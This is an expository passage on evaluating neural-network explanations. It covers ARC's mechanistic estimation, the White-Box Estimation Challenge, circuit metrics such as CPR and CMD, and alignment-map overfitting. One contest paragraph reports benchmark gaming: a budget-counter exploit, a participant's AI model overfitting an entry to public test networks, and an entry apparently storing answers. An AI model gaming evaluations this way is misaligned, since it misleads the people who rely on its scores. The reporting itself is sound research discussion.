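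The rule matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose the toy network also gave the opposite output whenever 20 particular components were all off. Random ablations would trigger this about once in a million draws. A predictor fitted to 50,000 ablations would probably miss this behaviour, and testing it on 1,000 new ablations would probably not reveal the error. Someone who deduced the network's behaviour from its weights could still find it.

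ARC accepts some learning from samples. For example, an estimator may learn from data how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, because nobody can deduce that. ARC treats the network itself differently because training has optimised its weights to make it look good to people, and perhaps to fool them.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Its rough test is whether an algorithm avoids random sampling, though ARC admits that this is not entirely correct. A benchmark built on the principle would therefore need people to judge which entries qualify.

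### Estimates for wide random networks

ARC's strongest results are for networks with random weights, as all networks have before training. These networks have no learned structure, so the estimator needs no advice. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). Each neuron in an MLP computes a weighted sum of all the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple function, here ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The task is to estimate the average of each output when the inputs are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve).

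For the first layer, a formula gives the answer without running the network. Take a neuron with two inputs and weights 3 and 4. Its weighted sum is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{3^2+4^2} = 5$, so its average after ReLU is $5/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 1.99$. Later layers are harder because their inputs are neither Gaussian nor independent.

To handle those layers, Wu and colleagues use cumulant propagation. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order ones are averages, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and those of higher order measure departures from a Gaussian. The method works as follows:

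1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. Calculate how the layer's weights change them.
3. Calculate how ReLU changes them, using a polynomial approximation.
4. Keep cumulants up to a chosen order $K$ and drop nearly all the rest.
5. Repeat for each layer and read off the averages at the output.

The mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$ as the width $n$ (the number of neurons per layer) grows. This depends on special handling of cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. When Wu and colleagues left out this step, the error stopped shrinking with width.

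They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, the fastest version needs time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$ to reach a mean squared error of about $\varepsilon^2$. Sampling needs time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, so the advantage grows with the width $n$. The proof assumes that the neurons apply polynomials rather than ReLU and that the target error is small.

The experiments used ReLU networks with 256 neurons per layer. The best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by a factor of 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once $K$ reached 4. Sampling with more evenly spread inputs beat ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

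The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 runs, it estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%. Sampling that many runs would usually miss such an event.

These comparisons are based on counts of arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method is often slower than sampling in wall-clock time. The method also relies on the weights being random. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and the estimator would need advice about which ones to keep.

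The Alignment Research Center has also tried the principle on other random problems. In *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products*, it reports that its methods roughly match or beat sampling at counting the solutions of random logical formulas, but lag behind sampling on permanents, which are calculated from a table of numbers.

ARC also made the stronger conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that this holds in several cases but is false in general. An internal OpenAI model, working with ARC, found the counterexample. It does not refute the original principle, which requires only matching sampling. But benchmark designers cannot assume that knowing a computation's structure will always let them estimate its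 average with less compute.

### A trained network with 432 parameters

Even tiny trained networks are much harder. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. One network, with 16 internal neurons and 432 parameters, reads ten numbers in turn and reports the position of the second largest. It is right 95.3% of the time. ARC's challenge is to estimate this accuracy mechanistically, with a mean squared error no higher than sampling would give with the same amount of computation.

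Sampling is a hard baseline to beat, because running the network on 1,000 random sequences takes little compute and estimates its accuracy to within about 0.7 percentage points. A single mechanistic estimate could also come close by luck, so ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions. Retraining the network from different random starts would be a better test but takes more compute.

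ARC's researchers understand part of the network. One neuron approximately stores the largest of the inputs before the latest one, and another stores how much the latest input raised that maximum. Three more help compute the maximum with one number left out, which is useful for finding the second largest number. The researchers used this idea to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate.

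Even so, the researchers cannot use this understanding to produce a competitive estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections, and the researchers have not managed to match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and nobody has worked out how much the approximations matter. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and ARC's estimate for that network roughly matched sampling.

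### The estimation contest

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest platform AIcrowd invited the public to improve on the estimates for random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allowed any method, including sampling, but predicted that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

The White-Box Estimation Challenge limits how much computation a predictor may use. According to AIcrowd, an entry is a program that receives a network's weights and returns the average output of every neuron, though only the final layer counts towards the ranking. The program may bring data files but has no internet access, and it has a fixed budget of arithmetic operations. The score is the mean squared error multiplied by the share of the budget used, with a minimum multiplier so that inaccurate entries cannot win by using very little computation.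 In the first main phase, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the networks were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, with a budget of $2.72 \times 10^{11}$ operations. That is enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of one network.

ARC's prediction did not hold in that phase. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep to help methods like cumulant propagation. Entries closed on 17 October 2026, and a participant said the winners would be announced on 15 November.

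A program can beat sampling without understanding the network, as one Phase 1 entry shows. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026) ran every network on the same 66,048 inputs, chosen without using information about any individual network. The inputs point in directions spread so evenly that, for any polynomial of degree five or less, the average over them equals the exact average over all directions. The mean squared error was about 2.7 times lower than that of ordinary sampling. Faster matrix multiplication also reduced the computation, which brought the score to 4.2 times better than sampling's.

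In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, another participant, jamesrahenry (2026), surveyed the published methods with help from a language model. Several leading entries used the same kind of fixed inputs. One team combined them with cumulant calculations, which reduced the error by 17.6%. The same team's estimator without sampling had about eight times the error of fixed inputs. Another entry, closer to a black-box predictor, was trained on 499,000 random networks to estimate a network's averages without running it, but its error was about 23 times that of ordinary sampling.

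The contest also shows how entrants can get round limits. The survey describes a fault in the operation counter that roughly doubled the effective budget of any entry using a certain function. One participant's AI model fitted an entry to the public test networks, and a second AI model detected this. Another participant, marius_binner, in *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, pointed out an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. The organisers replied that they would decide prizes on newly generated networks, where stored answers would be useless.

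### Whether beating sampling shows understanding

The entry with 66,048 fixed inputs used only general facts about the distribution of inputs, and it beat ordinary sampling. It would pass ARC's rough test for a mechanistic method because it involves no random sampling, but it still depends on the assumption that the inputs it tries represent the rest. Ordinary sampling is too weak a baseline, so a benchmark should compare explanations with the best black-box method that fits the same budget.

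An entry could beat that baseline without giving an explanation that people can read. According to jamesrahenry, after the organisers rechecked the Phase 1 scores, the leading public entry's error was less than a quarter of the lowest in any published write-up. Its method was unpublished at the time, and nobody could tell from the score whether it relied on the structure of each network or on a better choice of inputs. Publishing the code may not settle such questions either. Language models wrote much of the code for the entry with fixed inputs, and skye_nygaard describes the write-up's account of the method as a reading of code "I did not write line by line".

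ARC accepts that a successful estimator may be unreadable. It expects the structure of most networks to be too complex for people to understand fully, so in *Competing with sampling* the advice is a formal-language text for an algorithm to read, and it may be as large and incomprehensible as the network. In *AlgZoo*, ARC calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability". It wants an automatic method that works on large networks and can estimate any quantity of interest, and it cares more about uses such as estimating rare failures than about understanding for its own sake.

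Unreadable advice could still give understanding in the sense used here, if a procedure can use it to answer new questions without rerunning anything large. The matching sampling principle doesn't enforce that condition, because it allows an estimator as much time as sampling takes, and the estimator could spend all of that time running the network. An estimator gives evidence of understanding to the extent that it needs less computation than sampling. For the random networks of Wu and colleagues, the reduction in computation was large, but it came from a general theory of random weights, and those networks had learned nothing that an explanation could reveal.

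The test can also be too strict. ARC's researchers learned enough about the 432-parameter network to build a more accurate one by hand, but they would get no credit on a benchmark that scored only estimates of the original network's accuracy. To reward partial explanations, an evaluator could ask narrower questions, such as how ablating the neuron that stores the running maximum changes the output.

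## Limiting the form of the explanation to additive or sparse predictors

A small, fast model trained in advance to imitate the network can still satisfy limits on access and computing time. A benchmark can exclude it by accepting only predictors in a form that people can read. Researchers mostly use additive scores, which give each component one number, or circuits, which keep a few components and discard the rest.

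### What additive scores can express

An additive predictor for the 22,720 components of ResNet-50 is a list of 22,720 scores and a constant. Anyone can look up a component's score, sort the list or add up part of it. Shah and colleagues used such scores, without further training, to correct a classifier's individual mistakes, raise its accuracy on groups of images where it was low, and find the components behind a planted backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the output).

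The restriction limits a predictor's form but not how its scores are produced. COAR learns its scores from the same kind of records as a black-box predictor, and AirRep's scores come from a neural network that nobody can interpret. Requiring additivity therefore ensures that the result is a list of scores, but it does not prevent curve fitting.

A drawback of additive predictors is that a component's score stays the same whatever else is missing. Suppose a network has two components, each intact independently with probability 1/2, and let $a$ and $b$ equal 1 when the corresponding component is intact and 0 otherwise. If either component is enough to produce an output of 1, the best additive predictor is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac12(a+b)$. If the network needs both, it is $-\tfrac14 + \tfrac12(a+b)$. Each component scores 1/2 in both cases, so the scores don't show whether the components are redundant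 or work only together.

The constants differ here, but in larger networks they can match too. In the toy network with 30 components, A and B back each other up, as do C and D, and all four score 3/8. If A and C backed each other up instead, as did B and D, the best additive predictor would be the same, including the constant. But ablating A and B together breaks the first network and not the second.

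Backups, such as the backup heads described earlier, also distort scores that come from changing one part at a time. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured this distortion in the circuit that the language model GPT-2 uses to work out who receives something. Patching the primary heads had an effect of only 0.14, against 0.74 for their backups. The researchers then held randomly chosen later components at their original values so that these could not compensate, and the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

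Running the patch in the opposite direction can also reveal a backup. If either of two components is enough, corrupting one in a good run changes nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. If the network needs both, the pattern reverses. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that methods using only the corrupting direction cannot fully recover redundant parts, and that using both directions makes the circuits vary less across random seeds.

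### How benchmarks score circuits

A circuit is a small set of components that reproduces a behaviour when the rest of the network is ablated or patched. Many researchers select connections between components, called edges, instead of whole components. The full network reproduces its own behaviour perfectly, so a benchmark has to weigh a circuit's accuracy against its size.

The standard test of accuracy is faithfulness. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define it as

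$$f(\mathcal{C}) = \frac{m(\mathcal{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal{N}) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m$ is the network's raw score for the correct answer minus its raw score for the answer that would be correct on the input used for patching. $\mathcal{N}$ is the intact network, $\mathcal{C}$ is the network with everything outside the circuit patched, and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything patched. If $m$ is 4, 2 and −4 for these three, the circuit's faithfulness is $(2 - (-4))/(4 - (-4)) = 6/8 = 0.75$.

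A method usually ranks the edges, and the evaluator then cuts the ranking at several sizes. Writing $\mathcal{C}_k$ for the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the edges, MIB has two scores:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(\mathcal{C}_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \big|1 - f(\mathcal{C}_k)\big|\,dk.$$

CPR (the integrated circuit performance ratio) is higher for circuits that perform the task well. CMD (the integrated circuit–model distance) is lower for circuits that behave like the full network, and 0 is best. MIB estimates both from circuits of ten sizes, between 0.1% and 100% of the network's edges, counting a component as all of its outgoing edges.

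*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up competition that used the same tasks and a private test set. The table gives CMD for some of the original methods and one competition entry. The name task is to identify who receives something, and the science questions are the harder half of a school-level test.

| Method | Name task, GPT-2 | Name task, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 | Science questions, Llama-3.1 |
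|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Patching each edge separately | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Gradient estimates for edges | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| Gradient estimates for whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Competition entry that filters out unstable edges | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |

Patching each edge separately measures its effect exactly, but on Qwen-2.5 this method performs far worse than one that only estimates the same effects. Mueller and colleagues ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is slow, but they also point out that the effects of patching edges separately may not predict the effect of patching many together.

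CPR can exceed 1, because a circuit can favour the correct answer more strongly than the full network does. The best competition entry on GPT-2's name task averaged the rankings of four methods and reached a CPR of 2.43. Such a circuit performs the task well but misrepresents the network. For any one family of circuits, CPR cannot be greater than 1 + CMD. The gradient method for edges has a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 on this task, so the two figures must describe different families of circuits. According to *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), CMD is also flawed, because a method that correctly finds components that work against the behaviour will include them early, which lowers faithfulness and worsens its CMD.

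CPR and CMD give little weight to small circuits. Half of each integral comes from circuits that keep more than half of the edges, and only 1% from circuits that keep fewer than 1%. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore average faithfulness over the logarithm of circuit size and give no credit for values above 1. In one of their examples, one ranking recovers the behaviour with very few components, while another recovers nothing until about 1% of them are included and then overshoots. CPR and CMD both rate the second ranking as better, while the logarithmic score rates the first as better, by 0.76 to 0.59.

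They also developed a search method that scores whole sets of attention heads to account for interactions. Over 15 combinations of model and task, with one setting per model, its average logarithmic score for faithfulness was 0.59, the same as for patching one head at a time and ranking the heads by the result. Scores that ignore interactions can therefore still be good enough for choosing a circuit.

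The more faithful of two circuits of equal size can also be the worse one. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared circuits from four discovery methods on four language-model tasks. They measured how closely each circuit's output probabilities matched the network's, then checked on new prompts how often the circuit gave the network's answer. In 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method, the more faithful circuit matched the network's answers less often.

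We should expect some disagreement, because a tiny change in probabilities can flip a close answer. Geng and colleagues also made the circuits themselves by swapping parts of published ones. When they patched with values from other prompts, the disagreement rate was only 4.4% to 7.8%, and the favoured circuit typically matched 1 to 4 percentage points fewer answers. With zeros instead, the rate on a task about comparing years rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the favoured circuit matched on average over 25 points fewer answers. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, evaluates circuits in six ways because changing the type of ablation can reverse the ranking of methods.

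### A count of parts ignores what they contain

A circuit or predictor with few parts may still contain a lot of information. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well et al., 2025) points out that one weight could in principle store a whole text. If the text is written as a string of zeros and ones, putting "0." in front turns it into a single binary number. A short program can then recover the string by repeatedly doubling the number and removing the whole part, which is the next digit.

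The same trick works for interventions, because one sufficiently precise weight could encode the toy network's outputs for every possible ablation. A benchmark that counted only weights would score this lookup table as the simplest possible explanation.

Fixing the precision of each weight prevents this extreme case, but penalties that encourage sparsity can still let information build up. Abudy and colleagues started a search from a small network that handled matching parentheses perfectly and took 113 bits to write down. They penalised the sum of the absolute weights, a common way to encourage sparsity, and the search ended with a 753-bit network whose error on test strings was 7.5% above the optimum.

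Circuits in language models have a similar problem, because an MLP block (the multilayer perceptron in each layer, usually with thousands of neurons) counts as one component, just as an attention head does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits for six tasks from five models. In the two Gemma-2 models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the components in the circuits that one discovery method found. Across all five models, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. The circuits had few components, but most of those were components that every task uses.

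Circuits built from single neurons were much more specific to their tasks than circuits built from whole components, but less consistent from one example to the next. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for whole components. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish counting an explanation's entities from measuring its information in bits, and warn that a count treats simple and complex entities alike.

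### Many circuits fit the same network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation can fit a network perfectly. They trained networks small enough for a computer to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They ran every circuit as its own network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they looked for descriptions of its neurons as logic gates (such as AND or OR) that fit the neurons' values. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such descriptions each, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

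They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that could implement them. A candidate had to reach perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, meaning the network and the algorithm always gave the same output after corresponding internal values were swapped in both. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm search. No network had exactly one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm match. The circuit counts are lower limits, because this larger experiment considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

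Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These numbers probably overstate the disagreement, since some of the circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing. But choosing the smallest circuit does not resolve the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues report that sparsity could not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why one extra neuron should rule out an entirely different account.

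Nobody can list every circuit of a large language model, but there are signs of the same problem. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between circuits by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in either. The circuits that two discovery methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. This shows that the choice of method can affect the circuit found more than the choice of task does, though it doesn't prove that both methods' circuits are equally good.

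### What makes an explanation identifiable

A benchmark task is identifiable when only one admissible explanation gets the best score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network that copies its input $X$ (0 or 1) to two components, A and B. The output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so it always equals $X$. A candidate circuit keeps A, B, both or neither, and sets any component it leaves out to zero.

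Suppose the benchmark tests only predictions of the output on ordinary inputs. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all score perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B} and leaves a tie between the other two. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats them alike can break the tie.

The benchmark can also include questions that force one component to a chosen value. If $X$ is 0 and the evaluator sets A to 1, the real network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} does not include A and predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, so {A, B} is the only circuit that gives the correct output for every question. A rule that favoured small circuits, or allowed only one component, would have excluded {A, B}.

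Suppose at least one admissible explanation is perfect, and let $Z(\mu)$ be the set of admissible explanations that answer every question in the query distribution $\mu$ correctly. Adding questions can only remove explanations from this set, and dropping questions can only add them, so dropping questions cannot make a benchmark's task identifiable. Narrowing the admissible class can remove rival explanations, but it may also remove the correct one.

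Additive scores can be ambiguous too. Shah and colleagues fitted each set of scores to ablations that all switched off the same fraction of components, so adding 1 to every score and subtracting the number of intact components from the constant leaves every forecast for those ablations unchanged. The ablations determine which of two components has the higher score, but not whether a score is positive or negative. Including ablations that switch off a different fraction would determine the sign.

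A set of scores may not identify a mechanism even if it is unique. With enough random ablations of varying sizes, the toy network has only one best additive predictor, but a network with different backups has the same one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same distinction for patching, where a component's effect is well defined but a large effect does not establish that the mechanism is located there.

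### When the permitted form fits badly

A benchmark may also admit exactly one best explanation that is still poor. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines residual risk as the lowest error that any admissible explanation can reach, and recommends that researchers report it. The additive predictors for the toy network and for ResNet-50 both left much of the variance unexplained. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear form is evidently wrong for modern networks, but defend it because its predictions are accurate.

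An entry's error can exceed the residual risk, because a method may fail to find the best predictor of the permitted form. On the harder science questions, the best CMD in MIB was 0.18. Either no ranking of the edges does much better, or the methods failed to find one that does. For additive scores, an evaluator can fit the predictor to more and more ablations and check whether its error on new ones levels off.

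The black-box predictor is useful even if the rules bar it from winning. If it predicts the same interventions much better than an additive predictor that has stopped improving, the network has regularities that additive scores cannot express. A small gap is weaker evidence that additive scores are adequate, because the black box may also have missed some regularities. A benchmark should publish both predictors' results, along with the limit that noise places on the score.

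### When declaring the restriction is enough

One can reply that every explanation simplifies and that a restriction does no harm if everyone can see it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view, arguing that readers who know a benchmark admitted only a few candidate explanations can treat that restriction as an assumption rather than a finding. Méloux and colleagues likewise note that several explanations may be acceptable if the purpose is to predict or control a network.

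This reply works when the claim doesn't go beyond the assumed form. An example is "These are the best additive scores for random ablations of 5% of the filters." Someone choosing filters to ablate can test those scores directly. Declaring the form is also enough for comparing two methods that both produce additive scores. In both cases, the report should include the remaining error and any ties.

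The reply fails when someone claims to have found how the network works. If a benchmark admitted only the circuit {A} for the network with two copies, the task would be identifiable and the winner would score perfectly on ordinary inputs. The winner would still be wrong about B, even if the benchmark declared the restriction. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe a published case in which two research groups gave apparently valid but contradictory accounts of the same model. A benchmark that admitted only one of these accounts would hide the conflict, and resolving it would require an intervention for which the two accounts give different forecasts.

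## Limiting the step that turns an explanation into predictions

Even a short, readable explanation needs a reader, meaning whatever turns it into predictions. The reader of a list of additive scores only has to sum them, but a sentence about what an attention head does, or a diagram of an algorithm, may need a person or a trained model as its reader.

A powerful reader can produce accurate predictions without using the explanation. Suppose the reader for the toy network with 30 components is a large neural network trained on recorded ablations. Its forecasts can be almost perfect whether the entrant supplies the correct formula, a wrong formula or a blank page. Even if the explanation is only one line long, the forecasts come from thousands of fitted weights in the reader.

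### Where a reader can hide capacity

Some researchers score explanations by training a student model to imitate the model being explained. The student sees the explanations during training but not at test, and any gain in its accuracy counts in the explanations' favour. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, object that a stronger student gains more from the same explanation and can also learn things from the training data that aren't in the explanation.

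A language model that predicts a network's behavior from a text explanation can also draw on its own general knowledge. If the explanation says that the network completes sentences with the name of whoever receives something, the language model can predict many of the network's answers by completing the sentences itself. For example, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B of Li and colleagues often predicted the effect of removing a hint without any explanation of the target model.

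A probe is a model trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's internal values. A large probe may memorise which words have the property, and its accuracy is then weak evidence of what the network uses.

An alignment map translates a network's internal values into the variables of a proposed algorithm. In the competition that Arad and colleagues describe, entrants trained this map themselves and uploaded it along with its inverse and a list of the dimensions that encode the variable. Some entrants used non-linear maps, and Arad and colleagues warn that such maps are highly expressive.

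### How researchers fit an alignment map

Consider a task with four objects. The answer is "yes" if the first pair and the second pair show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. One algorithm for this task computes a variable $L$ (whether the first pair matches) and a variable $R$ (whether the second pair matches), then checks whether they are equal. To test whether a network works this way, researchers use a method called distributed alignment search:

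1. Choose two inputs. In the base input, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "no". In the source input, the first pair does not match.
2. Run the algorithm on the base input, but with the value of $L$ from the source input. Now neither pair counts as matching, so the answer becomes "yes".
3. Run the network on both inputs and apply the map to the internal values at one layer. Copy the coordinates that stand for $L$ from the source to the base, undo the map and let the network finish.
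4. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs, adjusting the map so that the network's answers agree with the algorithm's.

The network's weights stay fixed. The score is the interchange-intervention accuracy on new pairs of inputs. The map must be reversible, but it can still be extremely complicated.

### Why an unrestricted map can match any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if there is no limit on the map, a network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task. They make five assumptions:

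- The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different internal values at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some internal values that lead to it.
- The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

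These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, randomly initialised transformers almost surely satisfy the second. They also checked 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network and found no two that produced the same internal values. The theorem covers only swaps of values that the network can produce from real inputs, which are the swaps researchers normally use.

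The idea of the proof is easiest to see with one variable and one layer. Suppose the map turns the internal values for input 5 into the pair (5, 5) and those for input 9 into (9, 9). The first coordinate stands for the variable and the second for everything else. Copying the variable from input 9 into input 5 gives (9, 5), which no ordinary input produces.

The pair (9, 5) is enough to work out the algorithm's answer when the variable comes from input 9 and the rest from input 5. The builder of the map can turn the pair back into any internal values that are not already taken, and picks values that make the network give that answer. Such values are always available because uncountably many lead to any given answer and only countably many are taken. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

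The map therefore works as a lookup table for the algorithm's answers. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting. Their theorem doesn't guarantee that training on limited data will find such a map.

### Matching algorithms to trained and random networks

In practice, training often finds a map that matches the wrong algorithm. Sutter and colleagues compared linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the internal values, with non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks. In one experiment, they knew which algorithm the network used because they had trained it to do so. Two algorithms combine three equality checks, $P$, $Q$ and $R$, and always give the same final answer. One computes "$P$ and $Q$" and "$Q$ and $R$", then checks whether either is true. The other computes $Q$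 and "$P$ or $R$", then checks whether both are true.

For a network trained to use the first algorithm, linear maps gave that algorithm a perfect score at the layer where its variables were stored, and gave the second about 75%. With non-linear maps, the difference almost disappeared. When Sutter and colleagues trained a network to use the second algorithm, linear maps gave that algorithm 100% and the first about 65%, while non-linear maps gave both 100%.

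Non-linear maps also matched algorithms to networks that had learned nothing. On the task with four objects, they reached over 80% accuracy on randomly initialised networks, where guessing would give about 50%. Sutter and colleagues also tested the maps on Pythia, a family of language models, using the task of working out who receives something in a sentence. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps reached 100% on randomly initialised models of all four sizes tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The theorem does not cover these results, because it assumes that the network can do the task.

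The complexity a map needed to score well was more informative than the best score. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training, but one- and two-layer maps reached a perfect score only as training went on. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only for the fully trained model, and their score roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

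Some matches failed. One algorithm for the four-object task, which copies the first object and does all the comparisons later, scored about 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on those examples. When they used 1.28 million, it never exceeded 55% even on the training data, probably because the map was too small to store such a complicated function.

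In the main language-model experiments, the same names could appear in training and test sentences. When Sutter and colleagues tested on entirely new names, they could no longer match the algorithm to the random 410-million-parameter model. The trained model still scored 100% with a non-linear map and fairly high with a linear one. A benchmark could use such a test to detect a map that has memorised names. But the experiment involved only one algorithm, so it doesn't show that testing on new names would identify which of two algorithms a trained network uses.

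### The non-linear representation dilemma

Sutter and colleagues conclude from these results that a benchmark that allows only linear maps will miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, while one that allows any map will find every algorithm in every network. There is no principled way to choose a point between these extremes, and they recommend deciding case by case, using linear maps when there is reason to believe the relevant variables are linear.

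It is uncertain how much a linear rule would miss. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. A linear map cannot separate the two. But Geiger et al. know of no case where researchers have found a non-linearly encoded causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

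Linear maps can also mislead by linking causally unrelated features so that together they behave like the proposed variable. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which this happens. In one experiment, a map that combined a rotation with a further linear step made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations alone were less prone to such errors but failed on tasks that needed a more expressive map.

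*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three partial safeguards: giving each variable a separate group of the network's parts, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once. Separate groups would block the construction in the proof, which mixes all the neurons in a layer before assigning them to variables. Intervening on several variables would not block it, because the constructed map also gives the right answers for those interventions. The drawback of separate groups is that trained networks often spread a variable over neurons that also encode other things.

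### Does a perfect match count as an explanation?

Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older debate. In the 1980s and 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that under a loose enough definition of implementation, almost any physical object implements any computation. David Chalmers and others replied that the object's parts must also have the right causal relations. The theorem revives the problem because the matched network passes causal tests too.

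They accept the conclusion about implementation but argue that not every implementation is an explanation. Someone who has the map can control the network through the algorithm's variables, which is enough for a minimal definition of implementation. A good explanation should also help predict what the network will do on unfamiliar inputs or after further training. If a child solves the four-object task with shapes and faces by computing whether each pair matches, we can expect the child to succeed with arrows too. But a map fitted only to shapes and faces may give no prediction for arrows.

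This is also a reason to prefer simple maps, and it doesn't require assuming that every variable is linear. A map that follows the way the network stores and uses information is more likely to work on new inputs. Geiger and colleagues cite work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict a model's success on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

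They also say that the required maps were hard to learn in practice. This is true of the algorithm that copies the first object, but Sutter and colleagues found near-perfect maps for several other algorithms. A benchmark therefore has to limit the map, test it on inputs unlike those used to fit it, or do both, because it cannot rely on bad maps being hard to find.

### Adding up curves without fitting

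Another remedy is to allow the reader almost no fitting. Selbæk and Hammer do this for explanations of models that predict from tables of data. One such explanation is a partial dependence curve. Its height at a given value of a feature is the model's average prediction when that feature is set to that value in every row and the other features are left alone.

They shift each curve so that its average over the training data is zero. If $c_j$ is the curve for feature $j$, the forecast for a new row $x$ is

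$$g(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{p} c_j(x_j).$$

The only fitted number is the constant $\alpha_0$, which makes the average forecast equal the model's average prediction on the training data. Suppose a house-price model predicts 300 (in thousands) on average. If a house's size gives a reading of +40 and its age a reading of −15, the forecast is 325. The score is the share of variance in the model's predictions that these forecasts explain on new rows.

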